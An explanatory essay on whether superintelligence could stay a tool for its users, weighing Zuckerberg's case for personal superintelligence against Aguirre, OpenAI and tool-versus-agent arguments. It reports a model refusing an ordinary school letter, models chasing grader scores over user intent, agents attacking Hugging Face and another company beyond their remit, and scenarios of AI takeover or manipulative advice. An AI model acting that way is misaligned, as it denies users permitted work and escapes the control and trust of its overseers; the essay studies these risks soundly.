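# Can superintelligence be given to everyone as a tool, or would it come to dominate its users?

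## The question and the terms it turns on

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that would far exceed the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, including planning and persuasion. Several companies are trying to build one, and people disagree sharply about what would happen if they succeed. Views range from the claim that superintelligence can be given to everyone as a tool to the claim that it would come to dominate its users.

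Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, holds the first view. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of July 2025, he proposed that everyone should have their own superintelligence and use it for whatever they value. He argued the case at greater length in August 2026 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which aims to spread superintelligence widely and "give every person the ability to direct it". At its strongest, the claim is that ordinary people can use superintelligence as a tool, as they use a phone, and that people are freer and safer the more widely it spreads.

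The opposing claim is that an agent more capable than people would not remain a tool, whoever received it. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) writes that AI that combined superhuman intelligence with broad scope and independence of action would be "a second species of intelligence on Earth alongside ours". Others compare people in that situation to dogs, which do not direct their owners even when the owners are kind.

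Aguirre shares Zuckerberg's main fear, that a handful of giant companies will run everything through their AI systems. The two camps disagree about whether people would stay in charge of these systems if everyone were given them.

### The basic terms

Superintelligence requires a wide range of abilities as well as a high level of ability. A pocket calculator is far better than any person at arithmetic, but it does only arithmetic, and nobody worries about it. A superintelligence would be a single system with that kind of advantage in contract law, medical diagnosis, sales and the planning of a ten-year campaign.

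A tool produces an output when asked and leaves the choice and the action to its user. A route planner displays three ways to the airport, and the driver picks one and drives. An agent chooses and carries out actions over time to achieve a goal. A human travel agent told "get me to Lisbon by Friday" will book the flight, pay for it, and book another if the airline cancels. The user is the person the agent should act for, here the traveller, even if her employer pays.

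People don't clearly distinguish tools from agents in everyday speech, and neither does Zuckerberg. He calls personal superintelligence a tool, but the assistant he describes in Meta's 2026 essay is an agent by the definitions above, because it works around the clock, plans his daughter's baking recipes and orders the ingredients.

Alignment is how closely a system's aims match what the people it should serve want. If a family pays a builder on the day the kitchen looks finished, the builder may aim for a kitchen that looks finished, while the family wants one that lasts twenty years. The capability gap is the difference in ability between an agent and the person directing it. A homeowner can tell an electrician where she wants the sockets, but she cannot judge whether the wiring behind the plaster is safe. She can hire a second electrician to check it, but someone directing a superintelligence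 could not hire a human expert of comparable skill.

### Ability and goals are separate properties

A very intelligent system would not necessarily seek power or the good of everyone, because intelligence alone does not determine a system's goals. A chess program built to lose as fast as possible needs to evaluate positions just as well as one built to win, and a programmer could turn one into the other by flipping a sign. Aguirre breaks advanced AI into three parts, none of which is a goal: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks).

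Current systems offer some evidence of the same separation. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing OpenAI's newest model in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), found that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. That is one reviewer's impression, and failing to grasp what someone wants is partly a lack of ability. More tellingly, he complains that the model seems very good at pursuing whatever an automated grader will reward, whether or not it matches the user's intent. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the same tendency in frontier models generally, which put high scores on evaluations ahead of their designers' wishes. Its prominent example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in which OpenAI's agents skillfully pursued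 an aim that nobody at OpenAI had chosen.

All this shows only that ability and goals *can* vary independently. Training might still make some combinations far more common than others, so anyone who argues that superintelligent agents would seek control has to explain where that motive would come from, beyond pointing to their intelligence.

### Three things "dominate" can mean

In the most familiar picture of domination, the system seizes power against people's will, by force or deceit, like a bookkeeper who forges signatures until she owns the firm.

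Decisions can also pass to a machine with everybody's consent. A business owner who signs whatever his accountant puts in front of him still owns the business, but the accountant runs it. By December 2026 people were debating this prospect, which they called "handover". *AI #197*, by thezvi, reports that many participants said they opposed handing the future to AI, and that many also recognised that strong forces would push that way once anyone had built a superintelligence, even an aligned one. A handover would require only that the machine's decisions kept turning out better than people's own, even if it was obedient and meant no harm.

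Domination in the strict sense is different again. It means having the power to override another's choices at will, whether or not the power is used. A tenant whose landlord could evict her tomorrow for no reason is in this position even if the landlord is charming and never does it. (Republican political philosophers, whose account of freedom bears on the comparison with dogs, would call her unfree.)

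Aguirre's essay touches on all three. His line "we will grant power to it, or it will take it" covers handover and seizure. He adds that a superintelligence might treat people well or badly but the future would belong to it either way, which is domination in the strict sense. The three can occur separately. An autopilot makes most of the decisions on a flight, but it dominates nobody because the pilot can switch it off. A system that could overrule everyone but never did would dominate them without having seized power.

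OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, warns in *People must remain in control of the future* that an AI vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control" even if it is perfectly aligned. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, two of the company's founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have proposed that AI developers agree on evolving limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability.

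### Three strengths of "inevitably"

If superintelligence would inevitably dominate its users, then no way of building or distributing it would leave people in charge. A weaker claim is that domination is likely by default, meaning that it would probably happen if developers carried on roughly as they do now, though a deliberate effort might prevent it. An even weaker claim is that domination is possible, meaning that nobody has ruled it out.

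Aguirre comes close to the strongest version when he calls such a system "inherently uncontrollable". But he also says that building it is far from inevitable, and his essay urges people not to build it. So "inevitably" can describe the arrival of superintelligence or what follows, and a person can accept one claim and reject the other. OpenAI uses "may", so it claims only a possibility. Mother Jones found a consensus among the researchers most worried about AI takeover that such extreme outcomes deserve serious attention, even for next year, but are not inevitable.

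The three strengths of the claim need different support. An inevitability claim has to cover every possible design, so one design that avoided domination would refute it. The default claim needs evidence about the aims and behaviour that present training methods tend to produce. The possibility claim is easy to establish because it needs only one believable route to disaster, and it can still justify precautions, just as people buy smoke alarms without expecting a fire. If domination is inevitable, Zuckerberg's proposal fails. If it is likely by default, the proposal depends on someone finding a remedy before people are given superintelligence. If it is merely possible, he is recommending a gamble, and the remaining dispute is about how likely domination is.

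### Who has access, and who is in charge

Zuckerberg wrote in a July 2026 *Wall Street Journal* article that the defining question "isn't whether superintelligence will exist, but who will have access to it", according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). His question is about how superintelligence is distributed among people. Giving everyone access would not settle whether the person or the machine is in charge.

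The answer to one question doesn't settle the other. One company might have the only superintelligence and control it perfectly, and that company could then tyrannise everyone else. Or the company might be unable to control it. Everyone might have an obedient superintelligence, as Zuckerberg hopes. Or everyone might have one that nobody can control, in which case wide distribution would have produced several billion uncontrolled agents instead of one.

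The technology newsletter Platformer made this objection to Zuckerberg's 2026 essay, saying that it recasts AI safety as a matter of who holds power and leaves aside control over the systems themselves. The criticism is mostly fair. Zuckerberg does list human control of superintelligence among his concerns, and he counts "AI itself" among the parties that should not hold concentrated power. But he offers broad distribution as the remedy for that danger, as he does for the others. This might work if many agents restrained one another, but the claim that broad access helps with control would need its own evidence.

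### How far systems had come by late 2026

Progress was fastest where a computer can check the answer. On 21 November a mathematician at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, with Claude's help. Mathematicians were still examining the proof two days later, according to Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*. Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, soon treated the proof as settled, reporting that Anthropic had cut the version in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Models were much weaker at tasks that require judgment. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published its latest capability measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's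 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and the models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. At the research group Epoch AI, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the group's own work, and none met its standard for an employee. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents in the company's laboratory completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The tasks that models can complete are much shorter when more reliability is required. The writer Ramez Naam, a sceptic about fast timelines, estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models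 reach an 80% success rate on tasks of about nine minutes in Google's data and sixteen in OpenAI's, after a correction in the models' favour for ambiguous tasks and faulty software.

It is harder to say how quickly the remaining gaps will close. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its models were improving on well-specified tasks at around twice their earlier rate, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate, according to passages Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the researchers found most informative. Mother Jones reported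 that OpenAI, using a similar measure on its own models, found only a small increase in the rate of progress.

None of these systems meets the definition of superintelligence, because "nearly all cognitive work" includes the judgment and sustained practical work at which they still fall short. People disagree about how near superintelligence is. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argued after the Riemann announcement that models no longer lack intelligence but still lack know-how in particular fields, "plumbing" and experimentation. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who expect very fast progress, are still waiting for a narrower milestone, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect this to happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately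 slow down.

The argument is still about a system nobody has built, and it raises a series of questions. Could a superintelligence be a tool, or would it always be an agent? If it is an agent, would it have a motive to seek control over its users? If it had no such motive, could people still direct something so much more capable than themselves? Would it help to have billions of them, working for people whose interests conflict? And if every one of them obeyed its user, who would make the decisions in practice?

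## Zuckerberg's argument for a superintelligence in every person's hands

Zuckerberg first made his proposal in a short letter about what people might do with superintelligence, and within a year he had turned it into an argument about safety. In the letter, which Meta published on 30 July 2025, he promises everyone an assistant that knows them well and helps them reach their own goals, such as having an adventure or becoming a better friend. Smart glasses would let the assistant see and hear what its owner does through the day. He presents this as the next step in a long history of technology freeing people to choose what they do. Two hundred years ago, he writes, 90% of people farmed to survive, and much of humanity has since been able to turn to other pursuits.

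Zuckerberg contrasts his plan with that of unnamed others in the industry who, he says, would direct superintelligence "centrally" to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living "on a dole of its output". He treats who directs the AI and whether it replaces workers as one question, but they are separate. A government could direct a superintelligence to help people do their jobs, and a billion people with an agent each could automate one another's jobs without a central plan.

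Zuckerberg gives safety only a few lines in the letter. He expects "novel safety concerns" but doesn't say what they are. He writes that Meta must be rigorous about reducing them and careful about which models it makes open source, or available for anyone to download and change. This caution is in tension with his promise of a superintelligence in every person's hands, because if Meta judges a model too dangerous to publish, people can use it only on Meta's terms.

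Zuckerberg argued for having many AIs before he wrote the letter. RTTNews' *Mark Zuckerberg criticizes AI competitors for trying to create God* covers an interview in which he said "The future is not going to be one AI". His reason then was that people want to deal with many different people and businesses, and that AIs should reflect this variety. That reason is about what customers like, and it would equally support variety in products other than AI.

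### Balance of power and a new meaning for alignment

Zuckerberg (2026) made safety the centre of the case in *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, published in the *Wall Street Journal* on 28 July 2026. The article called balance of power, a state in which no person, institution or AI can impose its will on all the others, "the foundation of safety". Zuckerberg argued that if only a handful of institutions had superintelligence, they would inevitably have a controlling influence over economics, science and politics, which would limit other people's choices even if the institutions meant well. Such influence is close to domination in the strict sense, which doesn't require cruelty.

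He expanded the op-ed in Meta's essay of 10 August, which treats job losses, cyberattacks, government tyranny, foreign rivals and human control of AI each as a question of who holds how much power. *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto* (Heath, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg published when he did because Meta believed it would soon have much stronger models and he wanted people to understand his values. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) notes that a Meta model had hacked another company only days before the essay appeared.

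The essay also offers a new account of alignment, in which Meta's agents would share the goals and values of the person they work for, within "important legal and safety boundaries". Zuckerberg complains that most companies instead use alignment to enforce one central set of values. His example is a leading model that refused to help write a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical.

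Many people would find that refusal annoying, and he is right that a company has no business settling the matter for them. But somebody has to draw the legal and safety boundaries, and for Meta's agents that will be Meta, so the difference from its rivals is one of degree. The new definition also leaves the technical problem where it was. Deciding that an agent should serve Anna's goals and not the company's is a choice about whose goals to aim at. Getting the agent to really have that aim, including when nobody is looking, is just as hard whoever's goals they are. (Zuckerberg thinks that adoption by billions of people would show that alignment had succeeded.)

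Zuckerberg promised that Meta would again release some open-source models. According to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer the same day and said it would soon do the same for a version of Muse Spark 1.2. Glimmer has 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and can run on a laptop. Open weights serve his purpose better than accounts on a company's service, because a person who runs a model on her own machine doesn't depend on the supplier's goodwill. But the supplier also can't take the model back if it turns out to be dangerous.

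Zuckerberg writes that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. Under a new arrangement, Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. This goes beyond stating good intentions, even though Zuckerberg controls the company. But the arrangement covers only releases. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, from an environment that Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* describes as supposedly isolated, and a check before release would have come too late to stop them.

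Under Zuckerberg's plan, everyone would have access to superintelligence, but not equal access. Billions of people would get a free version, and those who wanted more computing power would bid for it in an auction. Governments would get early copies of new models while companies were still training them, so that they could repair weak points in critical systems. Zuckerberg holds that those who defend society against criminals and terrorists must always have more power and resources than the attackers. So his balance of power is deliberately uneven in places, and it depends on the defenders behaving well.

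### His statements in the autumn of 2026

In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that AI companies coordinate to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Zuckerberg disagreed. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) describes a post in which he wrote that each company has both the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and can act without waiting for the others. Meta had delayed Muse, its personal agent, for several months to work on safety and security. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) quotes him as saying that trust and alignment would soon be the capabilities that set agents apart, because nobody wants an agent that ignores instructions. He also supported independent evaluators. He later told NBC News that there was "plenty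 of commercial incentive to get this right", according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

The Muse delay is evidence that a company can slow down alone, but it is weaker evidence that one would do so when the stakes were highest. Zuckerberg wrote in his essay that even a two-month lead over competitors is incredibly valuable and that holding back American releases by a month could put the country's leadership at risk. A company that believed this would be slow to pause. Commercial incentives also push companies to fix only the faults that customers notice. Customers who would drop an agent for booking the wrong flight might keep one that serves them well while breaking into someone else's computer.

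Zuckerberg was more worried about companies that keep their best models to themselves, which he called "quite dangerous" in an interview covered by The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. He said people should decide what their AI works on, not "so-called experts sitting at a small number of labs". He also said that many people still don't know what to ask AI to do, and that his own agent suggests new projects. Those suggestions are probably useful, but they mean the agent already supplies some of the goals that its user is supposed to bring.

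By the end of October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts, according to KSAT's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026), and about a quarter of them used it on any given day. That is roughly 2.5 million daily users, compared with 3.64 billion for Meta's other apps. The figures show some demand for personal agents, but they can't be used to test claims about superintelligence because Muse is not superintelligent.

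The most surprising statement came from Meta's own chief AI officer, Wang, who wrote in November that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* also quotes his view that a good future is possible but probably requires the whole industry to leave its "default path". Nobody knows how to measure "1000x smarter", and Wang offers little argument for the claim. But it applies however many people have such a system, so distributing it widely would not solve the problem. His call for the whole industry to change course is also hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's view that each company can look after itself.

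### The argument step by step

This is a reconstruction of Zuckerberg's reasoning, based on the op-ed and the essay. The notes in brackets mark whether each step concerns power among people or between people and AI.

1. People hold different values and would make different trade-offs. (Power among people.)
2. No single superintelligence could serve all those values at once. (Power among people, despite the mention of AI.)
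3. Whoever holds far more power than everyone else leaves the others worse off. (Mostly power among people, though Zuckerberg counts AI among the possible holders.)
4. People who direct capable agents of their own check one another, and they check companies and governments too. (Power among people, provided that people do direct the agents. Whether they can is a question about people and AI.)
5. So the safe course is to give everyone a superintelligence to direct. (Both.)

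The claim about a single superintelligence belongs under power among people because the obstacle Zuckerberg describes is that people disagree with one another, which would also hinder a perfectly obedient machine. Almost everything he says about power between people and AI therefore depends on the words "who direct" in the fourth step. In his thought experiments, everyone has a superintelligent lawyer, cybersecurity expert or business adviser, and he assumes that the client gives the orders.

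The claim about concentrated power has the best support. Zuckerberg appeals to history without naming cases, but most readers can think of some. The claim also counts against any company that would supply agents to billions of people, including Meta.

Even if all of Zuckerberg's premises are true, his conclusion follows only if the sole alternative is a superintelligence in the hands of a few. But developers could also build none, as Aguirre urges, or accept the limits that Altman and Brockman propose. Zuckerberg replies that restricting capabilities leads to centralisation, especially if other countries don't restrict theirs. His reply also assumes that superintelligence will exist, which he doesn't defend in the op-ed. Wang rejects this assumption, calling it "lazy" to treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to make it safe.

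### Could one superintelligence be good to everyone?

Zuckerberg's most original argument is based on the diversity of people's values. *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI* (Knapp, 2026) quotes him as saying that it is "literally impossible" for a single benevolent superintelligence to be aligned with everyone at once. In the essay, he argues that any such system would have to put some values ahead of others, so it could not be benevolent to the people whose values it ranked lower.

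This point has some merit, as a small example shows. Three neighbours share a vacant plot. Ana would most like a garden, then a playground, then a car park. Ben would most like a playground, then a car park, then a garden. Cleo would most like a car park, then a garden, then a playground. Ana and Cleo therefore prefer the garden to the playground, Ana and Ben prefer the playground to the car park, and Ben and Cleo prefer the car park to the garden. Whichever of the three a superintelligence builds, two of the neighbours would have preferred the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in the eighteenth century. Greater intelligence can't remove it, because the cycle remains even with complete knowledge of what the neighbours want.

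Zuckerberg's proposal would not by itself remove the cycle, because the cycle does not depend on the number of machines. If Ana, Ben and Cleo each had a superintelligence, there would still be one plot and the same three rankings. Their agents might find a clever compromise, such as a garden on top of an underground car park, but a single system could have proposed that too. If being benevolent to everyone means giving everyone what they want, no arrangement can do it, including billions of personal agents.

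People usually mean something less demanding by benevolence. A parent who gives one child the front seat is not malevolent towards the other, and a judge can rule against someone after hearing her fairly. In this sense, a single superintelligence could be benevolent to people who disagree if it cared about how each of them fares and settled their conflicts in a way they could accept.

A single system could also serve people differently where their wishes don't conflict, which is most of the time. It can help a vegan plan her dinner and a butcher price his lamb. Muse already works somewhat like this, since one company, Meta, supplies it to millions of users. Zuckerberg could reply that each user directs her own agent, so the system isn't "singular" in the sense he fears. That is fair, but then his objection is to who gives the orders rather than to having one system.

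Where wishes do conflict, a single system could follow a fair procedure, such as a vote, a lottery or taking turns. Zuckerberg himself proposes an auction that would direct computing power towards "whatever people collectively find most valuable". One company would run it for people with all sorts of values, so he evidently thinks a common mechanism can be fair to all of them. Critics could reasonably object that an auction favours the rich, and people also disagree about which procedures are fair. But a world of personal agents needs procedures as well. Ana's agent and Ben's can't settle their conflict over the plot without courts, contracts or votes.

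Zuckerberg's best defence is to argue from power rather than values. Suppose one superintelligence ran a perfectly fair procedure for everyone. People would still depend on it to keep doing so, and they would have no remedy if it stopped. This is a serious objection to a single superintelligence, but it doesn't depend on the diversity of human values, since it would be just as serious if everyone had the same values.

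Disagreement about values also doesn't show that many systems are safer than one. Nearly everybody would reject the worst outcomes feared from superintelligence, such as an engineered plague or the permanent loss of human control. A system could be safe in this minimal sense without settling ordinary moral disputes, such as those over standardised testing. Having many systems also brings its own dangers. Platformer compares superintelligence to the dragons in the television series *House of the Dragon*, where a single dynasty with dragons imposes a brutal peace, but two rival factions with dragons fight a ruinous civil war. A fantasy series isn't evidence about AI, but the comparison illustrates why Zuckerberg needs a reason other than their owners' disagreement to think that rival superintelligences would restrain one another rather than fight.

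### OpenAI started with a similar aim

OpenAI started out with a philosophy very like the one Zuckerberg now presents as an alternative to that of the other AI companies. In their December 2015 announcement, its founders wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and be shared broadly and evenly. Altman and Elon Musk, the first co-chairs, gave the journalist Steven Levy a safety argument for this approach. Musk thought the best defence against misuse was for as many people as possible to have AI, and Altman expected that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor.

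OpenAI kept part of this aim. Within weeks of the announcement, co-founder Ilya Sutskever told the other founders in an email that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building powerful AI. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to spreading the *benefits* of AI widely, which is different from letting each person direct it, and expected safety concerns to reduce what it published. It released GPT-4 in 2023 without disclosing the model's size or how it trained it, though it did publish the weights of two smaller models in August 2025. A year later, according to Platformer, it was releasing its GPT-5.6 Sol model to selected cyber defenders and slowing the release of a newer model, Astra, because of how well it might hack.

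Hundreds of millions of people now use ChatGPT, but OpenAI keeps its strongest models on its own computers and decides who may use them and for what. It changed course partly for safety, but also because it needed enormous sums of money and faced competitors who could copy whatever it published, so its history doesn't show that wide distribution is dangerous. OpenAI's example shows that a company can sincerely promise to put AI under everyone's direction and then hold back as its models become more powerful and expensive. Meta's 2025 letter already contained an exception that would allow Meta to do the same.

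### A superintelligence with goals of its own

Some objections to calling a personal agent a tool have nothing to do with control. Sherry Turkle, who founded MIT's Initiative on Technology and Self, said "It's not a tool" after reading about Zuckerberg's baking weekends (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Zuckerberg’s vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT*). She meant that the agent brings a machine into a family's most intimate moments and takes over things that other parents savour. A family might reasonably disagree with her, and a tool can be intimate, as a diary is.

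Zuckerberg's own account of recursive self-improvement raises a bigger difficulty for calling superintelligence a tool. Late in the essay, he describes AI systems improving AI systems, with each generation speeding up the next. Any AI that does this, he writes, is "by definition directing and advancing its own goals". If a system directs its own goals, a user doesn't choose what it does, so by Zuckerberg's account a self-improving superintelligence is not a tool. It isn't a personal agent either, because it doesn't serve a user's goals.

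He argues that Meta and other companies should build such systems too, because a company that refuses to let its AI direct a large amount of computing power towards improving itself will fall behind. In his view, they should set aside enough computing power for this to stay competitive and commit the significant majority to people's own goals. His safety plan therefore includes superintelligences that nobody uses as tools, and he relies on the computing power that people direct to outweigh them.

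The self-improving systems may also shape the agents that people receive. If one of them designs next year's version of Muse, a family will get an assistant whose aims were set by a system pursuing its own goals. The family can still choose what to ask for, but it has no say in the aims the assistant learned during training and probably no way to find out what they are. Zuckerberg himself doubts that anyone can count on a superintelligence to be benevolent if people don't direct it, so he has little reason to assume that whatever it builds will be benevolent.

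Zuckerberg may have conceded more than he needed to. An AI can improve other AIs without choosing its own goals, just as an engineer can spend a career improving engines for her employer. A company could tell its system to cut the cost of training by a tenth, check the result, and then decide whether to continue. On this view, the danger grows as people stop setting the targets and checking the work. But Zuckerberg can't easily adopt this view, because by his own account a company that supervised its AI this closely would lose to one that didn't.

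Zuckerberg argues that letting an AI direct its own goals is not inherently harmful, so long as people hold more power overall. He says companies should watch the system's objectives and "coordinate and adjust appropriately" at any sign of harmful behaviour. (A few weeks later he told NBC that the industry didn't need to coordinate, although he was talking about the general pace of development.) His case therefore allows for some superintelligences that aren't tools, provided that the ones in people's hands do what people want and are together strong enough to contain the ones that don't.

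## Whether superintelligence could remain a tool

Zuckerberg's plan would be easier to defend if each person's superintelligence only gave advice. It could still mislead people or help criminals, but it could not pursue a project of its own. Researchers were debating whether such a system was possible a decade before ChatGPT, and much of what they wrote still applies.

### Karnofsky's case and Yudkowsky's reply

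In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for AI that only gives advice. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, a research group that expected powerful AI to be an agent and hoped to make it friendly. His argument, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, begins with Google Maps. Karnofsky saw no reason for a route planner to trick the driver, because it does not act to maximise any single quantity.

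On his account, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a set of data D. The tool then explains the calculation to its user, including what A would probably lead to and which other actions scored well, whereas the agent carries out A.

Suppose Marta's father has a rare kidney disease and she asks a superintelligence to find him a treatment. P might be his expected number of healthy years, and D might be his records and the medical literature. A tool would show Marta and his doctor a ranked list of treatments with the likely effects of each. An agent would order the drug at the top of the list and book a nurse.

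Karnofsky argued that nearly all modern software lets programmers separate choosing an action from carrying it out, so they can have the program explain the action instead of executing it. He suspected, without high confidence, that intelligence also works this way, scoring possible actions before executing any of them. He therefore expected that general AI could run as a tool, and that it would be extraordinarily useful and far safer in this form.

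Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, replied that explaining A is much harder than it sounds. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a tree of billions of move sequences. If a superintelligence recommends a new protein for Marta's father, his doctor can't confirm that the protein will fold as predicted, let alone that it will cure him. The system has to choose a few facts out of millions to show her, and its designers have to specify what makes one selection better than another.

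Yudkowsky gives an example, borrowed from a reader, in which a patient asks a system for the cheapest way to be rid of his disease. The system tells him that he will certainly die of it soon, and he ends his life, which eliminates the disease at no cost. The system only displayed a few sentences, but it chose them for their effect. *Tools versus agents* describes a case in which someone asks a system to prevent human suffering. The system finds two plans, killing everyone and curing every disease, and the person who must choose between them relies on the system's own summary.

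Designers have to choose how a tool produces its explanations, and the phrase "just explain A" hides that choice. If the system selects its explanations by predicting what the reader will do, it is acting on the world through the reader. If it fills in a standard form instead, it avoids this, but the form may have no place for the side effect that matters. None of this shows that a tool would mislead people. The leaflet in a box of pills can also omit an important side effect, and people still find leaflets useful, so Karnofsky's tool might be worth having even though it would be less safe than he hoped.

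Yudkowsky also doubted that software naturally takes the form of advice, since computers reallocate memory without waiting for permission and cars apply stability control automatically when a driver skids. The record since then is mixed. ChatGPT was much more general than Google Maps when it appeared in 2022, but it too answered a question and waited for the next one, roughly as Karnofsky had expected. Developers then began working to make such systems take actions. According to Aguirre, the big AI companies informally called 2025 the "year of the agent".

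### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and services

*Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, lists the four types of AI he distinguishes. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts on its own to pursue aims that may reach far into the future, although the guide notes that an AI with an ordinary office job would also count. A tool is a system that is not designed to pursue goals. An oracle can look exactly like a tool from the outside, but it may be an agent that can act only by answering questions.

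Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed in 2019 that people could have superintelligent abilities without any single general agent. They would use many AI services, each of which performs a bounded task with limited resources and then stops. For Marta, one service might search the literature, another predict which drugs bind to the faulty protein, and a third design a trial. Drexler argued that even very rapid progress in AI doesn't require an agent that rewrites itself, because services can automate the steps of AI research.

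Marta's request would go differently in each design.

| Design | What the system produces | Who chooses the treatment | Who acts | Where someone could catch a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | A ranked list with reasons | Her father and his doctor | The doctor | Before treatment, if the list mentions the problem |
| Oracle | An answer to the exact question | Her father and his doctor | The doctor | Before treatment, by asking again or checking the answer elsewhere |
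| Genie | A completed course of treatment | The genie | The genie | In a preview, or before the next command |
| Sovereign | Years of care, which it revises as it goes | The sovereign | The sovereign | After something goes wrong, if anyone can still step in |
| Services | A literature review, drug predictions and a trial plan | Whoever puts the pieces together | The hospital | Each time one service's output passes to the next |

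The guide argues that a genie's preview helps only when the genie already suspects that some detail might bother Marta. She would hear the plan before it began, but the preview has to leave nearly everything out. Suppose the best drug slightly damages hearing, and her father cares most about his string quartet. If the genie knows about the quartet, it will probably avoid the drug or mention the risk. Otherwise, it will leave out the hearing loss, and the family will approve the plan without knowing about it.

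Drexler's services give people more places to catch an error, but somebody has to combine them. Hospital staff could do it, but they would become the slow part of the process. If the hospital instead buys a service that picks the other services, reads their results and orders the next step, it has put an agent back in charge. The guide reports that Bostrom thought any of his types could more or less emulate the others, so the choice between them affects how people try to keep control but does little to limit what the system could eventually do.

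Advice also has wider effects when enough people take it. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, points out that route planners have changed traffic in whole cities because so many drivers follow them. A route that is best for each driver individually can slow everyone down. Billions of people following superintelligent advice would change far more than traffic, even if each of them were free to ignore it.

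### Acting without waiting is faster and cheaper

Gwern mainly argues that tools will lose to agents because agents get more done and because the freedom to act makes a system more intelligent.

His economic argument is that human involvement takes up a larger share of the total time as the machine improves. It uses Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that when some steps of a process speed up, the remaining steps limit how much faster the whole process can get. Suppose the search for a treatment takes ten days, nine for the machine's work and one for the doctor's review. Skipping the review would save a tenth of the time. If a better machine did the same work a thousand times faster, in about thirteen minutes, the search would take just over a day, nearly all of it review. Skipping the review would then make the search more than a hundred times faster.

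People can also make the result worse. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later players let the programs suggest moves and picked among them. Gwern writes that by about 2007, players were increasingly winning because the opposing human had made a mistake, sometimes a slip of the mouse. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings.

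But the pressure to drop human review is weak when review adds little to the total time. If the treatment needs a year-long trial, a one-day review adds less than 0.3%, and a hospital would gain almost nothing by dropping it. Delays from review are a serious disadvantage in stock trading, where microseconds matter, but a minor one where a slower process determines the timing, such as a kidney's recovery or a court's timetable. The delay also depends on how often people check. A daily check on a system that does everything else by itself would slow it very little, but requiring approval for each of its internal decisions would make it useless.

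### Choosing what to learn makes a system more capable

Gwern's other argument, about intelligence, is that a system that chooses its own experiments will tend to learn faster than one that takes its data as given. A drug trial with a fixed design gives half its patients one drug and half another until the planned end date, even if one drug is plainly failing after forty patients. A trial that can change course as results come in often needs only a fraction of the patients to reach an answer. Gwern extends the point to choices inside the machine, such as which part of an image to concentrate on, how long to work on a question and which examples to learn from. Yudkowsky had made a related claim before 2012, that an AI needs goals even to decide how to think.

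Gwern's conclusion looks stronger than it is because he calls all of these choices "actions". A program that enrols Marta's father in a trial is doing something to him, while one that concentrates on a corner of a kidney scan is not. Designers could let a tool make every internal choice on Gwern's list and still leave those that affect the outside world to people. The tool would then lose only the gains that come from running experiments itself.

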